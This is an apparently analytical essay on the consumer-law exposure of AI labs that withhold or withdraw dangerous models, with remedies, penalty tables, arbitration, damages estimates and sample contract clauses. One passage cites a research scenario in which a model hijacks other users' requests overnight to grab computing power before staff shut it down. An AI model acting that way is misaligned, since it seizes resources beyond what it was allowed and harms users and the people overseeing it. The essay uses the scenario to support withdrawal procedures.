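Suppose a subscriber paid $2,000 for a year of the example plan, and the order page named the strongest model. The terms may weaken that promise. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) say that the order process will describe what a subscription includes, but also that the company may change the contents and does not "guarantee that any particular piece of content, feature, or other service" will remain available. Without such a clause, the subscriber could probably prove a breach. But the plan costs $2,000, so a judge could easily award part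 of that sum instead of ordering the seller to restore the model.

The danger to other people is a further obstacle to an order restoring access. In Winter v. NRDC (2008), the US Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training, even though the sonar might harm whales, because the public interest in training outweighed that harm. A judge who believed that a model could break into hospital networks would be very unlikely to order a company to restore it so that a subscriber could get better answers.

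In Germany, by contrast, performance is the ordinary remedy for a broken contract. The Digital Content Directive also entitles consumers to have a faulty service put right, unless that is impossible or would cost the trader a disproportionate amount. A German subscriber could therefore begin by asking for the named model. The seller would object that providing it is dangerous, but the directive's exception refers to the trader's costs, not the safety of third parties. A court would probably still find a way to refuse, perhaps by counting the seller's potential liability to the hospitals as a cost.

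Section 232 of the Australian Consumer Law has the most favourable wording for a subscriber, because it lets a court grant an injunction requiring a company to "honour a promise". Under the same section, the court can order a refund instead, and a judge who accepted the safety evidence would surely prefer that.

### Maximum penalties

| Who brings or decides the case | Maximum for a company | Legal source |
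|---|---|---|
| FTC, through a court | $53,088 per violation | Code of Federal Regulations, title 16, section 1.98 |
| Connecticut's attorney general, through a court | $5,000 per wilful violation | Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Australia's Federal Court | The greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit from the breach, or 30% of turnover over the period of the breach if the court can't determine the benefit | Australian Consumer Law, section 224, as amended in 2022 |
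| Britain's Competition and Markets Authority | 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is more | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 |
| EU national authorities acting together | At least 4% of turnover in the countries affected | Directive 2019/2161 |

The FTC's civil penalty amount applies only to a company that violates an FTC order, knowingly breaks an FTC rule, or knowingly does something the FTC has already found unlawful in a contested case against someone else, according to the provisions listed in eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). The amount did not rise in 2026 because there was no cost-of-living adjustment that year, according to another agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026).

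Deceptive advertising alone does not normally carry a federal penalty, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744*. But National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists ROSCA, the online subscription statute, among the laws that do. The FTC therefore has a strong incentive to treat a false claim about a plan's models as a failure to disclose the material terms of a renewing subscription.

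The FTC also has an incentive to sue under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) when it wants refunds. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency's main power to seek injunctions did not allow it to recover money for consumers. The agency can still get refunds for a breach of ROSCA. The $2.5 billion Amazon Prime settlement, which rested on that statute, consisted of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers.

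Penalties per violation can add up to unrealistic totals. If the seller misled 500,000 subscribers and a court counted one violation for each, the federal maximum would exceed $26 billion. Courts must also consider the company's culpability, history and ability to pay, so the actual penalty would be a tiny fraction of that. The Connecticut maximum is more realistic. About 1% of Americans live in the state, so it might have 5,000 of those subscribers, and one wilful violation for each would cost up to $25 million in total.

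The British regulator can impose its fines without going to court. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum is $2 billion. The EU figure covers only widespread infringements that national authorities tackle jointly, and each country sets its own maximum for other cases. In Australia, a seller that gained A$20 million from a false claim could face a penalty of up to A$60 million.

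All these penalties are for the claim, the contract term or the missing disclosure. A lab can avoid further penalties by correcting its plan page, which takes less time than making a dangerous model safe.

### Arbitration and class waivers

Two subscribers with identical complaints can have very different prospects depending on which company they pay.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require American customers to take most disputes to a private arbitrator, one customer at a time. The Supreme Court upheld a class waiver of this kind in AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011). OpenAI's customers can still use small claims courts, and they can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. If the seller of the example plan used the same terms and removed its best model in the second month, most subscribers would learn they had a reason to opt out only after the deadline.

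Anthropic's terms, as Kahn quotes them, send disputes to the state or federal courts in San Francisco, so he could file a proposed class action there without first litigating whether he had to arbitrate.

Arbitration can become expensive for a company if thousands of people use it at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees. OpenAI's terms reduce this risk by grouping similar claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees, so 10,000 claims would become about 200 proceedings. A court might still examine such rules closely. In Heckman v. Live Nation (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's arbitration terms, partly because the results of a few early cases would bind customers who had no part in them.

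These clauses also don't bind regulators, and OpenAI has separate terms for customers in Europe. In McGill v. Citibank (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a company cannot make customers give up the right to seek an injunction that protects the public. OpenAI's terms let a court hear such a request after the arbitration is over.

Some customers sue in court despite arbitration clauses. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* (2026) describes a proposed class action filed against OpenAI in May over users' privacy, under a law that allows $5,000 per violation. A subscriber who loses access to a model usually has to prove an actual loss, so lawyers have much less reason to challenge an arbitration clause.

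### Proving the loss

A class action over a withheld model needs a way to calculate the class members' losses. In Comcast v. Behrend (2013), the Supreme Court required the calculation to match the wrong the plaintiffs allege. An expert would have to separate the value of the company's claim about the model from the value of the rest of the plan, perhaps with a survey in which people choose between hypothetical plans at different prices.

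A court can award customers nothing if they don't offer a valid measure of their loss. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws* cites Chowning v. Kohl's (2016), in which a shopper complained of false discounts. The judge rejected every proposed measure of the shopper's loss and remarked that the shop had apparently "stumbled across a gap in statutory coverage." A lab would make a similar argument if it kept charging $200 after withdrawing the model and most customers stayed. Subscribers could answer that many people don't notice a change or can't easily move their work.

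Buyers may also have to prove that they relied on the claim. Kahn says he upgraded because of the advertised multiples. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, only the lead plaintiff has to prove reliance, but the class can still fail if few buyers saw the advertisement, as happened in the Tesla drivers' case.

The personal-use requirement, which has defeated Kahn's own claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act for now, would also remove many customers from a class. In a class of 500,000, the court would need a way to separate people who write code for fun from people who write it for clients. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that its API services are "not for consumer use", which gives the company a useful argument but doesn't settle the legal question.

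Caps on liability are too high to limit a typical claim for a price premium. Anthropic caps what it owes a customer at six months' fees or $100, whichever is more, and OpenAI caps it at twelve months' fees. On a $200-a-month plan, the caps are $1,200 and $2,400, far above a typical premium. They would matter to an engineer who lost weeks of work because of a secretly weakened answer. California law does not let a company use a cap to escape liability for harm it caused wilfully.

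Under the same consumer act, a customer must give the seller 30 days' notice before seeking damages, so Kahn did not ask for damages under the act when he first sued. A seller that remedies the loss in time can block an individual claim for damages. To block a class claim, it must also find and compensate the other affected customers and stop the practice.

### An exposure calculation

Suppose the example plan has 500,000 subscribers who each pay $200 a month. The seller removes the best model but goes on advertising it for two months, and a court finds that the false claim added 10% to the price. These inputs are invented. The loss is:

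500,000 subscribers × $200 × 2 months × 10% = $20 million

Each subscriber would receive $40, before lawyers' fees. The total changes in proportion to the premium and the duration:

| Price premium | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | $10 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $20 million | $60 million | $120 million |
| 25% | $25 million | $50 million | $150 million | $300 million |

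If half the subscribers used the plan for work, the central figure under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act would fall to $10 million. Fixed damages could raise the estimate. New York, where about 6% of Americans live, allows $500 for false advertising even when the actual loss is smaller. For 30,000 New York subscribers, those damages would total $15 million. Anthropic's terms waive customers' claims under the laws of other places, but a New York judge might not enforce that waiver.

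Suppose the seller corrects its page on the day it removes the model and offers a prorated refund to anyone who cancels. The average monthly subscriber has half a month left, worth $100. If 5% accept, the offer costs $2.5 million. The cost would match the $20 million claim only if 40% accepted. The seller could instead give everyone a 10% credit for the rest of the month, which would cost $5 million and also compensate those who stay.

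Remedies would be far more expensive for annual plans. If all 500,000 customers had paid $2,000 in advance and had ten months left, a 10% premium on the unused time would come to about $83 million. Refunding the unused time would cost about $42 million for the 5% who left, or more than $800 million for everybody.

### Whether the threat could change a release decision

The plan in this example brings in $100 million a month, so a $20 million judgment equals about six days of its revenue. Anthropic is still in business after agreeing to a $1.5 billion settlement, which is 75 times as large (Law360, *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*).

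Competition probably puts more pressure on the seller than consumer law does. If withholding the model led 5% of monthly subscribers to spend a year with a rival, the seller would lose $60 million in revenue, three times the legal exposure, and could not win those customers back by correcting an advertisement.

Liability gives a seller the strongest incentive to release a model when customers have already paid for that specific model. Correcting the sales page protects the seller from claims by future buyers, but not from claims by people who prepaid because of the old page. Executives facing an $83 million claim, with only an uncertain estimate of the danger, might be tempted to judge the model safe enough. Avoiding that claim would still be a poor reason to release the model, because an attack on hospitals could lead to far larger claims.

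Plaintiffs with poor remedies may still use the cost of a class action or mass arbitration to obtain a large settlement, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. The firm also says that a missing remedy discourages lawsuits and gives the company leverage to settle cheaply. Either way, the company can end the dispute by paying or by changing its wording. After Kahn sued, Anthropic changed the name and the multiple of its top plan. No lab appears to have released a withheld model to settle a consumer claim.

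Weak claims could more plausibly make labs secretive. A lawsuit would allow subscribers' lawyers to demand test results and internal emails about the withheld model, and the lab's announcement of it might be their first piece of evidence. A cautious legal department might therefore advise a lab to keep withholding the model but stop telling the public that it exists.

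## Release terms that keep room for safety decisions

A lab can prevent many disputes over withheld models by stating in the contract when it may restrict a model and what customers get if it does. Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved wide powers to change their services but have promised customers little about how they will use those powers.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms allow

Anthropic's consumer terms date from October 2025. OpenAI has one set of consumer terms for most of the world and another, the *Europe Terms of Use*, for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Businesses sign a separate services agreement with OpenAI.

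| Terms | Notice | Money back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumers | Can change or suspend services "without notice"; tries to warn customers before ending a service | No refund promised for a change |
| OpenAI, consumers outside Europe | Advance notice if it ends a service; 30 days for harmful changes to the terms | Refund of unused prepayments if it ends a service |
| OpenAI, consumers in Europe | 30 days for changes that materially harm the customer | Prorated refund within 14 days of purchase; after that, mostly what the law requires |
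| OpenAI, businesses | Email if an update materially reduces functionality | Customer may leave, but fees are generally non-refundable |

Anthropic's terms give examples of urgent situations in which advance notice may not be feasible, such as preventing abuse, obeying the law or dealing with security problems. These come close to a list of safety grounds, but they only explain why Anthropic might not warn customers and don't limit when it can act. Anthropic does promise not to change a subscriber's fee during a period the subscriber has already paid for, so someone who pays for a year has a fixed price even though Anthropic can change the product during that year.

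Outside Europe, OpenAI promises a refund if it discontinues "our Services". That sounds more generous, but if ChatGPT kept running without its best model, OpenAI could argue that it had not discontinued its services.

OpenAI's European terms promise 30 days' notice, which may be more than the company could give in an emergency. The promise appears in a section on changes to both the terms and the services, and it has no exception for urgent dangers. OpenAI can suspend a customer sooner if the law requires it or if that customer's use could cause harm, but this doesn't obviously cover someone who only writes novels with a model that can also break into hospital networks. OpenAI lists "security or safety reasons" as an example of why it might make changes, but a European court could find those words too vague to count as the valid reason EU law requires.

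Leaving can be expensive for business customers. After OpenAI announces a material reduction, a customer has five business days to decide whether to leave and must then give 30 days' notice, so it pays for at least another month. Any unpaid minimum commitment also becomes due immediately unless the customer terminates "for cause", and it's unclear from the agreement whether leaving over a reduction counts. A firm that committed to spend $1.2 million in a year and left after paying $400,000 might owe the other $800,000. These terms are from the May 2025 agreement, but *OpenAI Business Terms*, published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, shows that the January 2026 version has the same five-day deadline.

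The companies can suspend a business customer mostly for what that customer does. OpenAI defines a "Security Emergency" as dangerous use by the customer or its users. ConductAtlas quotes Anthropic's grounds for suspension as a risk to Anthropic's services, a violation by the customer, or a law against serving that customer. None of these neatly covers a model that turns out to be dangerous when other people use it. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June, the ground about laws against serving a customer covered foreign customers, but the company would have needed another clause to justify cutting off American firms.

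### Retirement, previews and uptime

Labs also withdraw models because they are old. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. An older version, *Model Deprecations*, generally promised six months' notice and said Anthropic would guarantee each model until a date set at launch, at least a year ahead. Such schedules suit planned retirements but not emergencies. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 less than four days after launching it. However, Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of every publicly released model, so it could bring a withdrawn model back.

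A lab can gain more freedom by calling a model a preview. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer anything labelled alpha, preview, early access or beta "as-is", with no warranty that it will become generally available. OpenAI's business customers also have no right to leave over changes to beta features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company end a customer's access to its vetted-access programmes with whatever notice the programme's terms require, "if any".

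These labels are a poor fit for subscriptions that advertise early access as a benefit, because customers pay extra for the models that give them the fewest rights. In the EU, the label alone would probably not count as the consumer's separate acceptance of a lower standard.

An uptime commitment is a promise that a service will work for a stated share of the time. OpenAI's standard business agreement doesn't include one, only a promise that the services will match OpenAI's documentation in all material respects. If a customer negotiated 99.9% uptime, the service could be offline for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. An 18-day withdrawal like Fable's would break that commitment if the commitment applied to the model itself, but not if it applied to the API as a whole, because the other models kept working.

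### Advice on keeping the power to withdraw a model

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examine what a lab should do if it discovers that a model it has released is dangerous. The title refers to any restriction on a released model, from banning one user to shutting the model down. They warn that a lab faces legal risk if its contracts don't cover its power to withdraw a model, and advise labs to tell customers in contracts and public statements that a model may be withdrawn.

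They also advise labs to decide in advance which dangers should trigger a restriction and who may order it. In one of their scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests overnight to get more computing power. The head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep, because the response plan allows it.

O'Brien and colleagues' advice on money is the most relevant to consumer law. If a lab owes customers compensation for every hour a model is offline, it has a reason to restore a dangerous model too soon. They therefore suggest that labs exclude exceptional cases from uptime commitments. They also suggest that labs work out the cost of refunds before release, so that it doesn't discourage a necessary withdrawal. Labs would warn customers in order of need, starting with those whose safety depends on the model.

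A model may become harder to withdraw the longer it has been on sale. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either.

A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), repeats the advice to prepare for such restrictions, because testing before release can miss risks and later improvements or uses can create new ones. Neither paper drafts the contract terms. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether American or European regulations affect such contracts, but left the question to lawyers. European regulations clearly do, so a lab that followed only the researchers' suggestion to leave itself "sufficient breathing room" could have a clause that a European court would refuse to enforce.

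### Clauses for the example plan

The sample terms below show how the seller of the example plan could apply this advice. A lawyer would have to adapt them for each country.

> Your plan includes the most capable model we offer to individual subscribers without an application. Your account page names the current model. The plan does not include models we are testing or models we supply only to approved users.

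Under this clause, the seller promises a class of models instead of a named one, so it can replace an old model without breaking the contract. The clause alone gives customers little protection, because a seller that withdrew its best model would still comply by supplying the best one left. The terms on credits and cancellation have to provide the rest of that protection.

> We may restrict, suspend or withdraw a model if we have evidence that people could use it to cause death, serious injury or major damage to computer systems, that it could cause such harm by acting without permission, or that its safeguards against such harm have failed. We may also do so if the law or a government order requires it. We will not use this power to save money or computing capacity, or to move a model to a more expensive plan that anyone can buy.

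Customers can tell from these grounds when a withdrawal might happen, which is what European courts look for. The seller will sometimes still need to ration computing power, but it should cover rationing in a separate clause with ordinary notice. The safety clause would then be more likely to survive if a court found the rationing clause unfair.

> Our head of safety makes this decision. If waiting would be dangerous, the safety manager on duty makes it. That person records the evidence, the alternatives and the reasons within 24 hours. We review each restriction every 30 days and lift it when the reasons no longer apply.

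The duty manager can act first and write the record afterwards. The record would help the seller show that safety was its real reason, but only if the seller follows the procedure. A seller that skipped its reviews would breach its own contract.

> We will email you at least 30 days before a restriction that makes your plan worse. If waiting that long could cause serious harm or break the law, we will email you as early as we safely can, and always before the restriction starts. The email will describe the restriction, when it starts and your right to leave.

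Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive has no exception for emergencies, so a seller can't be sure that half an hour's notice would be enough. It can at least email customers before cutting off access, as Anthropic probably had time to do on the evening it withdrew Fable.

> If our safety systems block a request because of something you wrote, or something the model read for you, a weaker model may answer. We will tell you each time and name that model. You can turn off this switch to a weaker model, and the conversation will pause instead. We will never lower the quality of an answer without telling you.

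Anthropic already offers this kind of visible fallback for its Opus models and lets customers turn it off. Its safety checks also cover files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so text the customer never typed can trigger a fallback. The last sentence of the clause rules out weakening a model without telling the customer. A lab that wants to keep that option should leave the sentence out, because breaking the promise would be worse than not making it.

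> If a safety restriction takes away the best model that your plan included when you paid, we will credit you 25% of each day's fee. The credit ends when we restore the model, when we add one that scores at least as well on our published tests, or when the period you paid for ends.

The 25% figure is invented. On the $200 plan, it gives a credit of about $1.67 a day, or $30 for an 18-day suspension. With 500,000 subscribers, that suspension would cost the seller $15 million, which it could calculate before launch. In the EU, the credit could not replace any larger price reduction the law allowed, so the terms should say that customers keep their legal rights.

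> If a restriction makes your plan worse in more than a minor way, you can cancel within 30 days of our email or of the restriction, whichever is later. We will refund the unused part of your payment and charge no exit fee.

This clause gives every customer roughly what Article 19 gives European consumers. It would also help a toxicologist who still has access to the best model but now gets answers from a weaker one for most questions. A version for business customers should cancel any remaining minimum commitment as well. It could exclude safety restrictions from an uptime promise but still require the lab to pay the daily credit, so that customers get some compensation and the lab doesn't face unlimited penalties.

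### Three safety decisions under these clauses

Suppose the seller finishes a stronger model in March, discovers that it can break into hospital networks, and postpones its April launch. Subscribers keep the model they had, so they get no credit and no special right to cancel. A clause saying "we may change anything at any time" would produce the same result, because the seller hasn't changed their subscription plan. If the seller had advertised an April launch, neither version of the terms would make that advertisement true.

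The clauses matter more if the danger is in a model that subscribers already use. Suppose testers report the danger at 6 p.m., the duty manager decides at 8 to withdraw the model, and the seller emails subscribers at 8:30 and switches the model off at 9. The model returns 18 days later with a new safeguard. A monthly subscriber gets about $30, and a subscriber who paid $2,000 for a year gets about $25. Either can instead cancel and get a refund for the unused time. If the new safeguard blocks many harmless requests, as Fable's did when Fable returned, that is a further restriction, which the seller must also announce.

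If the seller can't build a good enough safeguard and permanently restricts the model to vetted organisations, the monthly subscriber receives credits until the next renewal and can then decide whether the plan is still worth $200. An annual subscriber with ten months left can stay and receive about $417 in credits, or cancel for a refund of about $1,667.

A seller that meets the conditions of Article 19 could drop the credit for permanent restrictions, even in the EU. But more annual subscribers might then leave, and each refund would cost four times as much as the credits.

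The wording makes the most difference in the second and third cases:

| | "We may change anything at any time" | The specific clauses |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably hold against monthly subscribers; less certain against someone who prepaid for a named model | Probably hold, but the seller must follow its own grounds and procedure |
| European Union | Probably fails, because it gives no valid reason | Probably hold if the notice was reasonable and customers can leave |
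| United Kingdom | Could well be unfair, and might contradict what the seller told buyers before the sale | Better chance, because buyers agreed to a described class of models |
| Australia | The seller must prove that it needs such a wide power, and risks a penalty | Easier to justify, because the seller acts on stated grounds and offers refunds |

An American seller that chooses the specific clauses has less freedom in the United States than it would under the vague one. It could instead use different terms in Europe, as OpenAI does. Using the specific clauses everywhere would be simpler to advertise and would provide much of the notice that Connecticut now requires.

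### Matching the sales page to the terms

A careful contract won't protect a seller whose sales page promises something else. Most buyers are even less likely to read the terms of service than the linked help pages in Kahn v. Anthropic. The seller should therefore rewrite its advertising together with the contract:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "Access to our most capable models" | "Includes the most capable model we offer to individual subscribers. Only approved organisations can use some stronger models." |
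| "Early access to new models" | "Once a new model passes our safety tests, this plan gets it before our $20 plan does." |
| "The new model arrives next month" | "We are testing a new model and will add it if it passes. Choose this plan for what it includes today." |
| "A year of our strongest model for $2,000" | "A year of our best public model for $2,000. If we withdraw it for safety reasons, you get a credit or can leave with a refund." |

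The new versions are longer and less exciting, and the seller must still ensure they are true. The seller can also name the current model, as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly do on their plan pages, provided it says next to the name that the model may change.

A seller that withdraws a model in an emergency has to correct its advertising the same night, as well as switch off the model. Before launch, it should list every place that mentions the model, including scheduled emails, paid advertisements and app store descriptions, so that the duty manager can have those claims removed in time. If the seller can't change an app store description quickly, it should leave the model's name out of it.

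### Commercial abuse and unforeseen dangers

A lab could still invent a danger for financial gain. With 500,000 subscribers, the 25% credit costs the lab $25 million a month. If the lab could earn $40 million a month by using the model's chips for other work, it would still profit from withdrawing the model. The credit therefore deters false safety claims only when the lab would gain less from them than the credit costs.

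The written record is a better safeguard against large ones, because a court can compare it with what the finance department wrote at the time. O'Brien and colleagues suggest including outsiders, such as auditors or even competitors, in the review after an incident. The seller could promise such a review in the contract, which would let someone independent check the evidence without publishing anything that would help an attacker. But the lab would still make the first judgement alone, since nobody else would have its test results at that point.

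A list of grounds can also be too narrow. A model might turn out to be dangerous in a way that nobody had thought to test for, and O'Brien and colleagues want staff to be able to act even when a danger doesn't meet any threshold set in advance. The seller could add a separate clause for this:

> If we discover a danger of similar severity that we did not foresee, we may restrict the model in the same way. We will tell you what kind of danger it is.

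A European court might find "similar severity" too vague. If the clause containing that phrase were separate from the listed grounds, the court could more easily strike it out and leave those grounds in force.

Even if no clause covers a new danger, the seller can switch the model off, though it might owe subscribers a lower price or a refund. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that labs could share such losses through a mutual insurance fund like those shipowners use, with rules to stop members from relying on the fund without contributing fairly.
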